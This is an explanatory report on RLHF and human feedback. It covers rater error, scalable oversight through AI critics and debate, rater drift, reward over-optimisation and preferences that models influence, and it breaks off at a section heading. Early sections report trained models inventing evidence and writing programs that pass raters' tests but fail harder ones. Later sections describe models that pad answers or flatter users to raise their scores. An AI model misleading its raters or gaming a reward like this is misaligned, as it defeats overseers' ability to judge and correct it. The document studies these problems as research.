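In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct decisions.

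For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

| Training reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
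|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training made the models hardly any more accurate, but raters approved their outputs more often. Most raters got worse at judging in all three versions, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. The raters didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs. The trained models invented more plausible evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' tests but failed harder ones.

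Hiring more raters would not have fixed the reading results. After training, raters approved wrong answers at least 65% of the time, so a majority vote would usually have approved them too.

A later reanalysis casts doubt on how far this applies to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage. During training, the language model saw too little of it to work out the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly, it could earn a higher reward only by making its answers sound better.

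Chandna and colleagues gave the language model and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They then shortened the passage for the language model and hid it from the reward model again, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the fall in the original setup also depended on the language model used or the way it answered.

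The reanalysis also has limits. Chandna and colleagues retrained only the reading model with general preferences, and did not repeat the study with human raters. They also found that roughly a third of the problems in the programming task had been shortened, but did not test whether fixing this changed the result. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

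Both results can be right. If a reward model can check an answer against the source, accuracy is a good way to earn reward. On a task that no rater can check, such as a long research project, a model may be closer to the original setup, where the model could only learn to persuade. The comparison is imperfect because a capable model might know the right answer even when its raters do not, whereas the model in the experiment usually couldn't have known it.

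### Whether assistance raises the ceiling

AI assistance might let raters catch errors they would miss alone. An early success was CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time when the code contained naturally occurring AI errors. AI critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked flawless.

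The critics sometimes invented bugs. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors therefore improved the labels by rejecting false criticism. This is useful, but advocates of scalable oversight hope people can play a larger role.

Debate has given clearer gains over a single adviser, although accuracy is still modest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for one side whether or not it was true, lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 60.0% but tended to make people more confident.

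Carro and colleagues tested less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft, on 507 people across five experiments. They deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the general topic. People in the main debate group chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of people with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that the main debate group had about 92 people, so the margin of error on its final figure is roughly ten points. Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but these people may still have done little better than chance afterwards.

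Combining independent judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

Even these groups were less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 working alone. That model, though weaker than the debaters, chose the true statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate, so a developer that only wanted correct labels on these questions would have done better without the people. But the statements were about published facts that the model could have learned in training, and debate is meant for questions where no judge has that advantage.

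In earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. This fits the theory, since debaters who know no more than the judge have little to reveal. Experiments with a hidden text may therefore overstate how much debate would help with hard reasoning, where quoting the right passage isn't enough.

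In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers combined human and AI judgements to produce labels that were more accurate than either alone. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. The AI was much less reliable when its confidence was low, so the researchers kept its confident verdicts and gave people the other 280 sentences. On those, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combined labels were 89.3% accurate.

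The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with these harder sentences. Search results and quotations from the evidence worked best, raising the accuracy of the combined labels to 91.3%. This implies that the assisted raters got about 85% of the 280 sentences right. When the researchers also showed the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, raters trusted it too much. As raters got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

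Dividing the work like this could ease a shortage of experts more than hiring would. People judged only about 15% of the sentences. If specialists could likewise leave 85% of a million judgements to AI, the 500 in the earlier example would finish in a little over two years instead of 15. But the AI must be less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and a developer needs trustworthy answers to check this. In DeepMind's experiment, those answers came from high-quality human raters, so, like sandwiching, it can't show whether assistance would let anyone judge better than the best humans.

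### Where a proof checker can decide

In mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof without human judges. A developer can therefore reward a correct proof even if no rater has time to follow it or would understand it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, and decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

Physics answers are harder to check automatically, even when a problem has a definite answer. PHYBench, another of the question sets Ansari and colleagues audited, includes a problem about the tension in a rope tied around three balls. The model answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of each ball, and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model zero. Of the 56 apparent errors the team examined in that set, 40 were grading mistakes of this kind.

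Answers to open questions in physics are hard to check because a physicist has to decide which effects to include and which assumptions are reasonable, and a proof checker can't verify that those choices suit the real world. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to AI agents similar to those that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures. By September 2026, the agents had not fully solved any of them.

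Advice mixes facts that experts can check with choices they can't settle. A pharmacist can say whether two medicines interact, but how much to tell a frightened patient about a rare side effect depends partly on what the patient wants. On an ethical question, such as whether someone should give up a job to care for a parent, an expert may notice considerations that other people miss, but another expert can accept all of them and still weigh them differently.

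Research taste is a sense of which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, and it can take years to learn whether an idea was good. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents were good at debugging, which developers can reward with automatic tests, and poor at recognising when their evidence was too weak. Training that improves mainly what developers can check would produce that pattern, although two projects are too few to establish the cause.

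## Changes in raters' standards and values during a campaign

Drift is a change over time in how raters judge the same item. For example, a physicist who rejects a research plan in March may approve the same plan in May. Drift can affect any campaign that lasts more than a few days. A rich developer can shorten a campaign by hiring more people, but then beginners will produce a larger share of the labels. The developer will also run new campaigns for new models, and it needs to know whether raters mean the same thing by a "good" reply as they did last year.

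### Why the same item gets a different label

Tiredness and boredom can change a rater's labels, and may have done so in the Setswana study, but drift has at least five other causes.

| Cause | Example | Are the labels wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | A new rater misses invented citations in March and catches them by April | The early ones are |
| Comparison with recent outputs | A decent reply gets 8 out of 10 after a run of poor ones and 5 after a run of excellent ones | Yes, if the developer wants a fixed scale |
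| Revised instructions | In April the developer tells raters to prefer shorter replies | No, but the March labels follow a rule that no longer applies |
| Turnover of raters | Strict raters leave and lenient ones replace them | Not necessarily, since each person may be consistent |
| Change in values | After a big data leak, raters care more about privacy | No |

Comparison with recent outputs should distort scores more than it distorts choices between two replies, because a rater choosing between replies sees both on the screen. Such comparison can also change what raters count as harmful. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues found that people widen a category when examples of it become rarer. If harmful replies become less common, raters may start flagging milder ones without noticing that their standard has changed.

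Turnover can change the average approval rate even if no individual rater's standards change. Suppose 100 raters each approve 50% of replies, and 40 of them leave. If their 40 replacements each approve 62.5%, the overall rate rises to 55%.

### What pooled labels add up to

A reward model trained on labels from the whole campaign learns an average of the standards that raters used. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* expresses the pooled probability that A beats B as an average of the probabilities under each standard, weighted by that standard's share of the labels. As with shared errors, collecting more labels does not remove a shift that many raters have in common.

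Combining labels collected under different standards can favour an answer that nobody ranked first. Suppose A is a brief reply, B a medium one and C a thorough one. In March, raters slightly prefer A to B and strongly prefer B to C. The developer then revises the instructions, and in May raters rank the replies in the opposite order. If each month supplies half the labels, the combined data can favour B.

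| Comparison | March | May | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| B preferred to C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A preferred to C | 93% | 7% | 50% |

In the pooled data, B beats both A and C, although A came first in March and C came first in May. B is therefore a compromise between the current instruction and one that the developer has withdrawn. A compromise like this might be sensible if it were between two groups of current users.

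Drift can also be confused with differences between subjects. If raters prefer brief replies in March but thorough ones by May, and the campaign covers coding in March and medicine in May, the reward model will learn to prefer brief replies about code and thorough ones about medicine. The developer may take this for a real difference in what people want from the two subjects.

### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

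For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (November 2025), Zhang, Wang and Chen asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, a median of 23 days apart. In each wave, a participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, taken from a recent paper close to their own field. The human-written idea was the same both times, but participants did not know that an idea would be repeated. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity.

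The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. Individual scores changed much more. Test-retest reliability was 0.586 (95% interval 0.348 to 0.759), where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice and about 0 that the second scores were unrelated to the first. One person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be 95% confident that the person's opinion had changed.

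The low reliability is very weak evidence of a shared drift towards leniency. Judging by the published figures, removing the average rise of 0.44 would increase reliability only from 0.586 to about 0.59. Nearly all the inconsistency came from people's scores moving up or down by different amounts. Some people may have changed their standards, and others may have been unsure both times. The study can't separate these explanations because each person rated only one idea twice. If each participant had rated five ideas twice and given all five higher scores the second time, a change of standard would be much more likely.

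Participants' priorities seemed more stable than their scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each criterion contributed to the overall score and found no significant change between waves. Ratings on the individual criteria were less stable, with a weighted kappa of 0.60 for originality but only 0.28 for clarity. So a scientist might care about clarity as much as before but rate the same idea's clarity differently.

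The researchers could not explain the changes by the idea's position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it, the time of day or the number of days between waves. Another 24 people rated all seven of their ideas twice, to test whether familiarity with the survey raises scores. Their scores rose by 0.13 points on average, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51, which is too wide to rule out a rise of 0.44.

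Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to tune an automatic evaluator, which then chose the AI ideas for the second wave. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the score of the unchanged human idea also rose, by 0.44. When the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, they found a loss of 0.16 and concluded that the improvement had disappeared.

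That conclusion is too strong, because the interval around the corrected figure, −0.77 to 0.45, includes the full gain of 0.29. Subtracting a single re-rating per person made the result much noisier. But without the repeated idea, the researchers could not have told whether the ideas had improved or the raters had become more generous. A developer who compares this month's scores with last month's has the same problem.

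### Criteria that change as people grade

People can revise their standards within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced programmers use a tool for writing automatic checks of AI outputs. A model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants marked its outputs as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that matched their marks.

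Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Another participant had to decide how to treat hashtags only after noticing that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

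Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They argue that people need criteria to grade outputs, but only find out what their criteria are by grading. If so, a developer can't write complete instructions before the campaign starts, however much it spends.

Some of these revisions are improvements, and others may just lower the standard. A person who switches from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" may have realised that the first rule was too strict, or may have got used to the model's mistakes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes similar changes among both experts and lay users, and raises the question of how far people were reacting to the particular outputs they had seen. A developer could check by having people start with the same criteria and showing them outputs from different models. If those who see the weaker model's outputs end up with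 looser rules, the model's performance is affecting their standards.

Telling raters to be consistent doesn't solve the problem of changing standards. One participant in Shankar's study twice gave a bad mark to an output they did not think was bad, to match earlier marks. Their labels would have looked stable, but the later ones did not reflect what they thought.

A developer could run a trial round in which raters grade a varied set of outputs, settle the criteria with them, and then discard or redo the trial labels. One participant suggested making everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. A trial should keep most of the effects of early learning out of the final labels, but raters will still need to decide how to judge new kinds of output as they appear.

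### Exam raters and late recruits

Examiners have worried about drift for decades because a student's grade should not depend on when somebody read the essay. *Problems in stabilizing the judgment process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguished between raters gradually departing from agreed criteria within one scoring session and raters applying the criteria differently in different sessions. If a rater were consistent all day on Monday and equally consistent, but stricter, on Thursday, checks within each day would miss the change.

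The longest record covers the writing test of a national exam in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) reports that individual raters' strictness and consistency changed over time, which made it hard to predict one year's ratings behaviour from another's. Past data also became less useful as raters joined and left. A developer that measured each rater's strictness once and used that figure to correct their ratings from then on would therefore be relying on outdated information.

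Raters' average standards can be much steadier than those of individual raters. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that scoring in mathematics was relatively stable. In English, raters became slightly stricter on short answers, while on essays they became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The estimated total effect of drift on students' results was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

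The two findings are compatible, since individual raters' drifts in different directions partly cancel out. Exam scoring also has advantages that many AI campaigns lack, such as rubrics that stay the same for years. A small average effect on students' total scores doesn't guarantee a small effect on a reward model. A student's total combines many answers, some of which may need no human judgement, but a reward model may learn how to treat a rare kind of request from a few dozen labels given in one week.

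New recruits can differ from earlier ones even when they come from the same source. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, recruited people on Prolific to judge whether news interviewers had paraphrased their guests. Everyone had about 15 minutes of training, which included comprehension and attention checks. In the first part of the study, people trained on six days in June 2023, and those who came later took longer and passed fewer checks.

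Wegmann and colleagues did not know why. Perhaps keen, experienced workers take new tasks first. For the rest of the study the researchers recruited everybody at once, which a large developer can't easily do if it needs thousands of people. It can keep the same pass mark, as Wegmann and colleagues did, but if later applicants are weaker, it will have to test more of them for each person it hires. That is partly a matter of cost, but if suitable people run out, the developer will have to wait, lower the pass mark or manage with fewer raters.

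### Evidence of stability

Some raters change very little. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) studies the phrase "rather than", which has become much more common in research papers about language processing. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase and marked each one as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing which papers the sentences came from. To measure drift, the team showed each rater 80 of the items again without telling them which ones.

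One rater gave 61 of the 80 items the same label as before, and the other gave 67 the same label. Most changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first rater changed three items to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to another label. The second changed two items to "annoying" and none from it. On this test, neither rater was clearly becoming more irritable.

However, the second rater found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the raters labelled on a different day. Chance could only just produce a difference this large, and the batches did not contain exactly the same mix of papers. But the hidden repeats could not have detected a change in standards between batches, because each item was repeated within the same batch. As in Quellmalz's distinction, the ratings were steady within a batch but may have changed between batches.

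A third set, of 2026 papers that the raters labelled later, adds to the uncertainty. The first rater's rate rose to 17.9%, from about 11.5% in both earlier batches, while the second rater's fell to 5.0%. The first rater also reported becoming more sensitive to some uses. Zamaraeva and colleagues sensibly analysed this set separately. We can't tell how common such changes are from two raters who helped to design the study.

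Large declines also seem to be rare in short, simple tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 of them (0.7%) became less accurate by more than ten percentage points from their first 100 photographs to their last 100. Two of the workers whose accuracy changed gradually still passed the attention checks, so checks for obvious carelessness may miss slower drift. Labelling photographs is easier to do consistently than judging replies, because the object in a photograph doesn't depend on the rater's standards.

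### Detecting drift with anchor items

A developer can measure drift by inserting the same anchor items throughout a campaign. Educational testing has an established version of this. When a testing organisation reuses a question, it has its current raters rescore some of the original papers to see whether they score more strictly than the original raters did. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) studied how the design of such checks affects the results.

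The number of labels required depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. Suppose raters approve about half of the anchor replies, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With separate, independent labels in each wave, the number per wave is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5/0.05² ≈ 1,570

This costs about $5,200 a wave at the four minutes per label and $50 an hour used earlier. Weekly checks for 20 weeks would cost roughly $105,000, a small part of a $3.3 million wage bill. Detecting a shift of one point would take 25 times as many labels.

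Collecting many labels is easier than collecting independent ones. If ten raters each supply 157 labels, and differences in strictness create a correlation of only 0.02 between labels from the same person, the 1,570 labels carry about as much information as 380 independent ones. If a different ten people label the next wave, the developer could easily mistake a difference between the groups for drift. It is better to spread the anchor items over hundreds of raters.

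Giving the same items to the same people in both waves takes fewer labels, because each person's strictness and each item's quality cancel out. The number of items needed then depends on how often people change their answers. Detecting the same five-point shift takes about 630 repeated items if they change a fifth of their answers, and about 1,000 if they change 32%, as in the small ChatGPT study. But memory of the first answer could hide a real change in standards. A longer gap between waves reduces this risk but delays the result.

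The anchor items used to catch raters who guess are poor at detecting drift, because their answers are obvious and a modest change in standards hardly affects how raters label them. A change large enough to move a reply's approval rate from 50% to 55% would move a 95% rate only to about 95.9%, and detecting that would take about 9,000 labels per wave. To monitor drift, a developer needs borderline items, which usually have no agreed right answer.

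Finding a shift doesn't reveal its cause, so the developer needs some comparisons:

- If returning raters have changed, but new recruits with the same training judge the anchor items as the first raters did, the change probably comes from doing the work.
- If new recruits have changed as well, values in the wider population may have moved, or different kinds of people may be applying.
- If nobody who stayed has changed, turnover explains the shift.
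- If the shift begins on the day new instructions arrive, the instructions are the likely cause.
- If anchor items get lower scores after excellent replies than after poor ones, raters are comparing them with recent outputs. The developer can test this by randomising what comes before each anchor item.

Yeh and colleagues similarly recommend collecting preferences on a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, as organisers of some language-technology competitions do. They warn that tracking changes in values takes a lot of resources, particularly when nobody knows which values will change or how fast. They suggest concentrating on values that have changed quickly in the past, using opinion surveys, news and social media as a guide.

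### Which standard to train on

A developer that has found drift can keep the original standard, follow the latest one or model both. The right choice depends partly on the cause. If early raters hadn't learned to spot invented citations, the later standard is better, and the developer should recheck the early labels. If the instructions changed on purpose, it should apply the new ones to old items as well. If raters were reacting to a run of excellent replies, there is no particular reason to prefer the latest standard. If some raters left and others replaced them, the developer has to decide whose judgements it wants, and shouldn't prefer anyone because of when they joined.

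Real changes in raters' values are harder to handle. Keeping the original standard makes scores comparable over time and prevents a brief public mood from changing how a model behaves, but it also preserves views that people have since reconsidered. Yeh and colleagues give the example of ideas about inclusivity, which can change with culture, law and ethical argument, so a model trained on feedback from several years ago may not fit today's expectations.

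Following the latest standard gives more weight to recent opinions, which aren't always wiser, and uses less of the data. If the developer halves a label's weight for every month of age, a three-month-old label counts one eighth as much as a new one. In a long campaign with equal numbers of labels each month, the current month's labels carry about half of the total weight.

The developer can model both standards by recording the date, the version of the instructions and an anonymous rater code with every label, and including them in the reward model. The same reply might then get a score of 1.2 by March's standard and 0.4 by May's. Anchor items help to separate changes in raters from changes in the outputs they saw. If the developer fits the two standards entirely separately, each fit uses only half the labels, and its random error is about 40% larger. The developer still has to choose which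 score to use when training the language model, but the choice is visible and can be reversed without collecting the labels again.

### Preferences that the AI has influenced

The choice becomes more difficult when the model itself has changed what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) describes this situation mathematically. The usual framework for an AI that makes a series of decisions scores each step with a fixed reward function. In the paper's framework, the person's reward function can change over time, partly because of the AI's actions. The same step may therefore score high under the person's later preferences and low under their earlier ones.

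Suppose a user scores frank replies 7 out of 10 and flattering ones 5. Months of frank replies would not change these preferences, but after months of flattering replies the user would come to enjoy flattery and score it 9.

| | Frank replies | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the preferences the user started with | 7 | 5 |
| Score by the preferences the user ends up with | 7 | 9 |

A developer that trains for the highest later score will get the flattering model, even if the model intends no manipulation, because training reinforces whatever leads to high scores. Using the user's starting preferences avoids this. But suppose the user is a student, and the choice is between ready-made answers, which start at 7, and exercises, which start at 5. After months of exercises, the student has learned to value them and scores them 9. The scores are the same as in the flattery case, yet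 many people would welcome this change. A rule based only on these scores must either allow both changes or block both.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and found that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. They also showed that existing training methods can systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

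In a single round of RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains, so changing the raters' standards would not increase the language model's reward. Influence on raters is more plausible over several rounds, because raters who read thousands of a model's replies may come to see its style as normal before they supply the labels for the next reward model. The same could happen on a larger scale if a developer trains on approval from ordinary users, who may talk to the model every day for years.

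Nobody has shown publicly how much RLHF raters' values change, whether from AI influence or other causes. Zhang and colleagues followed scientists for a few weeks, Shankar and colleagues watched programmers for about an hour, and the exam studies concern people who score students' work. Yeh and colleagues argue that feedback goes out of date, but did not measure how quickly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that public datasets often have timestamps but lack reliable codes for individual raters, and usually don't record what raters had seen before or how long they had been working. The companies that run the largest campaigns could collect these records. They could then give the same borderline comparisons to people who have rated a model for a year and to new recruits of similar backgrounds, and see whether the two groups want different things.

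## Labels that go out of date as the model changes

Labels can lose value even if raters never change their standards. If raters compare a model's replies in March and the model is then trained on those labels, by May it may write replies unlike any that raters have judged. The March labels are still correct, but they are less help in scoring the new replies.

Suppose raters in March compared answers of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one, because the shorter one left something out. A reward model trained on these comparisons might learn to add 0.3 points for every extra 100 words. This rule works well enough up to 200 words. But training a language model against this reward model makes its answers longer, and an 800-word answer will score 1.8 points above a 200-word one even if the extra words are padding. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model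 Overoptimization*, use length as an example of this failure and mention trained models that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Reward models are generally less reliable on unfamiliar text. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found that accuracy fell on unfamiliar prompts and responses, and fell more on unfamiliar responses. RLHF changes a model's responses, so developers want on-policy labels, meaning labels on outputs of the current model or a close predecessor.

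### Over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation is the name for the decline that Stiennon's team saw when it optimised too hard against one reward model. Measuring with human raters how quality changes over the whole course of optimisation would have taken a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

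They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. The gold score followed a different formula in each case:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement in the gold score, and d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the average log ratio of new to original probabilities, the same ratio that RLHF's penalty uses. The constant α sets how fast the outputs improve at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement as d grows.

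With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, keeping the best of 10 answers improves the gold score by 0.90. The improvement peaks at 1.25 with the best of 1,400 and falls to 1.16 with the best of 60,000, although the smaller reward model gives that last answer an even higher score. The team chose its best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it at 60,000.

More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons helped little. Penalising the model for moving away from the original had much the same effect as stopping training early.

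The gold model's labels were correct by definition and unaffected by fatigue, yet over-optimisation still happened, so better raters would not be enough to prevent it. Doing without a separate reward model doesn't prevent it either, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons.

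### New labels and old ones

The usual remedy is to collect labels on the new model's outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance d in k rounds of reinforcement learning, with fresh labels each time, would add βd log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds about 0.69βd, as does going from two to four or from four to eight. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

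*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds, with a gold model labelling answers to 1,000 prompts in each. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model on labels from every round worked better than using only the newest labels. Much of that advantage probably came from the amount of data, since the pooled set was four times as large by the end, but the old labels were clearly still useful. An over-optimised language model was hard to fix, and restarting from the original model each round worked best.

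The gold model's standards stayed fixed throughout. When raters' preferences change, old labels can do harm, and *Controllable AI* (2026) describes research in which giving older comparisons exponentially less weight worked better than weighting them all equally. A developer should therefore keep old labels if only the model has changed, but discount them if the raters' preferences have changed too.

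Collecting more labels on one model's outputs brings rapidly diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved for a simplified case that the achievable improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The labels help pick out the best of what the original model can write, and each further improvement takes a much longer search. If the improvement is proportional to that square root, going from one million comparisons to ten million raises the improvement by 8%.

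The formula fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, even when noise changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The labels came from another large reward model, not from human raters. Aouad and colleagues left to future work the use of human labels and of comparisons chosen based on earlier results.

Some researchers are trying to keep reward models up to date without new human labels. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the field is moving towards updating the reward model and the language model together. In the paper's own method, the reward model scores the language model's current outputs and is then trained on those scores, leaving out ambiguous cases. This adapts the reward model to new outputs, but if it already rewards padding, training it on its own scores is unlikely to correct that.

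### A six-week contract and a 14-batch campaign

Fresh human labels take weeks to arrive. In the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes, the developer and the supplier agree on detailed instructions, and the supplier then delivers a batch of labels each week for about six weeks. The two sides use the first batches to work out what they want and how to get it, so the developer usually has to throw out more of these than of later batches. The developer hopes to see the labels improving its model by week four or five.

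This schedule leaves little room for mistakes. A developer whose training software isn't ready can't tell the supplier what to fix, and the labels go out of date. The developer often can't postpone the work either, because it has booked the raters in advance. A team doing this for the first time may spend the last weeks collecting labels on outputs from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on labels they never use in a final model.

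Meta followed the same cycle on a larger scale for *Llama 2* in 2023. It collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew as Meta added raters and the existing ones gained practice. Each rater wrote a prompt and compared replies from two variants of the model. Meta trained five versions of the model and collected labels on the latest one before each new round, because the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on outputs that were not in its training data.

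As the model improved, more of the comparisons were between replies of similar quality. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons where they had called one reply significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Each later label may therefore have carried less information, even though it was more up to date.

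Relying only on the newest outputs also caused problems. When Meta trained the third version only on replies from the second, that version got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best replies from all earlier versions largely fixed this.

### What more raters can't speed up

Hiring more raters speeds up only the labelling. Suppose each round needs 100,000 comparisons at four minutes each, or about 6,700 hours of work, and that checking the labels and retraining both models takes four days. With 500 raters working six hours a day, the labelling takes 2.2 days and the whole round 6.2. With 5,000 raters, the labelling takes less than two hours, but the round still takes more than four days, so ten times as many raters cut the total time by only about a third. The rounds also have to happen in order, because nobody can judge the next model's replies until that model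 exists.

The extra raters also need training, which can take more hours than the labelling itself. A rich developer can avoid repeating this training by keeping raters on its staff between rounds. But a new model makes new kinds of mistakes, and somebody has to notice them, decide how raters should treat them and check that the raters have understood. Much of this can't be done until people have seen the outputs, as with the programmers in Shankar's study.

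### Ordinary users as raters

People who use a chatbot are already judging its current outputs, and they know what they meant by their requests. Many chatbots let them give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some occasionally show two replies and let them pick the better one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If one in a thousand made one comparison a week, OpenAI would get 500,000 on-policy comparisons a week, about five times Meta's average weekly batch.

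However, users have no particular reason to choose carefully. The developer can't easily test them with anchor items or repeated items, because they ask their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user pairs of replies from two models of different strength. Careful users should prefer the stronger model's reply more often than not, while people who click at random will choose it half the time. In their model,

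P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive person would pick it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for pure guessing to 1. If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's reply in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an η of 0.2 picks it in about 27. An algorithm similar to Dawid-Skene estimates how attentive each user is, and the developer drops the labels of the least attentive.

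Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. Dropping the 20% who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original by one to six percentage points. Dropping them made no difference when both replies came from the same model, because careful and careless users then looked alike.

Real users would be harder to sort. Someone who picks the stronger model's reply 60% of the time might be careful but ask questions on which that model is only slightly better, or might mostly guess on questions where it is always better. Cai and Li avoid this problem by assuming that μ is known and the same for everyone, so a careful user who likes the weaker model's plain style will look careless. The method also can't detect a bias that attentive users share. If the stronger model flatters people more, those who enjoy flattery will look especially reliable.

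### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

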